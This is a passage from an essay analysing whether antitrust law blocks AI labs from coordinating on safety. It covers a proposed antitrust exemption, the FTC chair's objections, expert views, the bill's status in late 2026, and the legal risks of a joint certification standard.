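The precedent cited is cybersecurity. In April 2014 the two agencies announced that antitrust law shouldn't prevent companies from sharing information about cyber threats. Doubt remained, so Congress passed an exemption in December 2015. The new bill copies much of that law, but the cybersecurity exemption covered exchanges of information and assistance, not agreements to hold back products.

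Some evidence suggests that the legal barrier is lower than this. OpenAI has said that it doesn't need an exemption. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025 without one, and the Frontier Model Forum's members already share some information. Labs also have commercial reasons to keep secrets from one another, and a lawyer's warning is a convenient excuse for doing so. The article in Just Security acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries play a part, though it describes antitrust fears as a central factor.

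Federal officials objected to the companies' requests. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits to AI development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The two requests are consistent, because a lab that fears a race could want either solution. But if the government set the limits, the labs wouldn't need an antitrust exemption to follow them. Ferguson's criticism is therefore stronger against a long private slowdown than against an urgent response to a newly discovered danger.

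Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports a similar complaint. A "moat" is business slang for whatever protects a company from competitors. The article says companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Critics outside the administration agreed, including Hanley and Rao (2026), who call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and propose another way to organise safety talks.

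Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, also opposed an exemption. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (17 November 2026) quotes them anonymously. Several thought the rule of reason could handle genuine cooperation, and the most common view was that agency guidance would help. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred guidance to an exemption and objected to letting agencies or courts weigh safety against a loss of competition at all, which *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids.

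The experts' answers are more convincing about sharing information than about slowing down. Felstead likewise expects most joint testing and incident sharing to survive the rule of reason, and agency guidance could reassure cautious lawyers. But a court might rule an agreement to delay models illegal automatically, whatever the agencies advised. If Congress wants labs to be able to delay models together without that risk, it will probably have to pass a law that exempts such agreements or imposes the delay itself.

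Neither route had produced a law by early December, as far as public records show. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists only the bill's introduction in the Senate, and PolicyRisk (2026) lists no recorded votes. Supporters had also tried the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, a September Semafor report, says senators had secured a narrow exemption in that bill earlier in the year. The agencies don't appear to have issued their new guidance either, so labs still depend on the ordinary law and the research-venture statute.

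### What would make a joint AI standard vulnerable

The labs' planned authority would face the most legal risk if its founders controlled decisions to exclude other companies' products. In *Allied Tube*, the steel company was held liable even though it had followed the association's rules and sincerely feared plastic conduit. Suppose three labs that sell access to models they run on their own servers voted to certify only developers able to monitor every user. No open-weight developer could qualify, and the vote would look much like the one against plastic conduit. The labs would be safer if independent experts made the decision, open-weight developers had a real say, and anyone refused a certificate could appeal.

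The way companies enforce a standard can matter more than its content. A certificate does limited damage if customers are free to ignore it, but it can do far more if the companies behind it agree to withhold something rivals need, as the gas utilities allegedly did. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all sell computing power that other AI developers use. If they agreed to refuse service to any developer without the certificate, a court might automatically rule the agreement illegal. Each company would run less legal risk by setting its own conditions for customers, provided that it really decided alone.

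A standard should also leave companies free to do better. Setting a minimum number of tests carries fairly little legal risk, but an agreement not to exceed that minimum would resemble the European diesel cartel. Companies that agreed on a common date for introducing a safeguard, and promised not to introduce it earlier, would be doing what the American car makers were accused of. Discussing release dates, prices or computing budgets would add to the risk, and a safety standard rarely requires it.

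A standard that requires one lab's method is harder to defend than one that requires a safety result. A rival that could remove the same danger more cheaply with its own method could point to a less restrictive alternative. The rival would still have to show harm to competition, and it might fail the second part of the Krattenmaker and Salop test if uncertified open-weight models kept prices down.

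Internal messages could decide a close case. A lab's engineers may support a test because it catches dangerous behaviour, while its sales staff send messages celebrating the trouble it will cause a competitor. The sales messages wouldn't make a sound standard unlawful under the rule of reason, which depends mainly on effects, but they would help a rival argue that the safety reasons were a pretext. Under the Schiff and Banks bill, the lab could also lose its exemption because of them.
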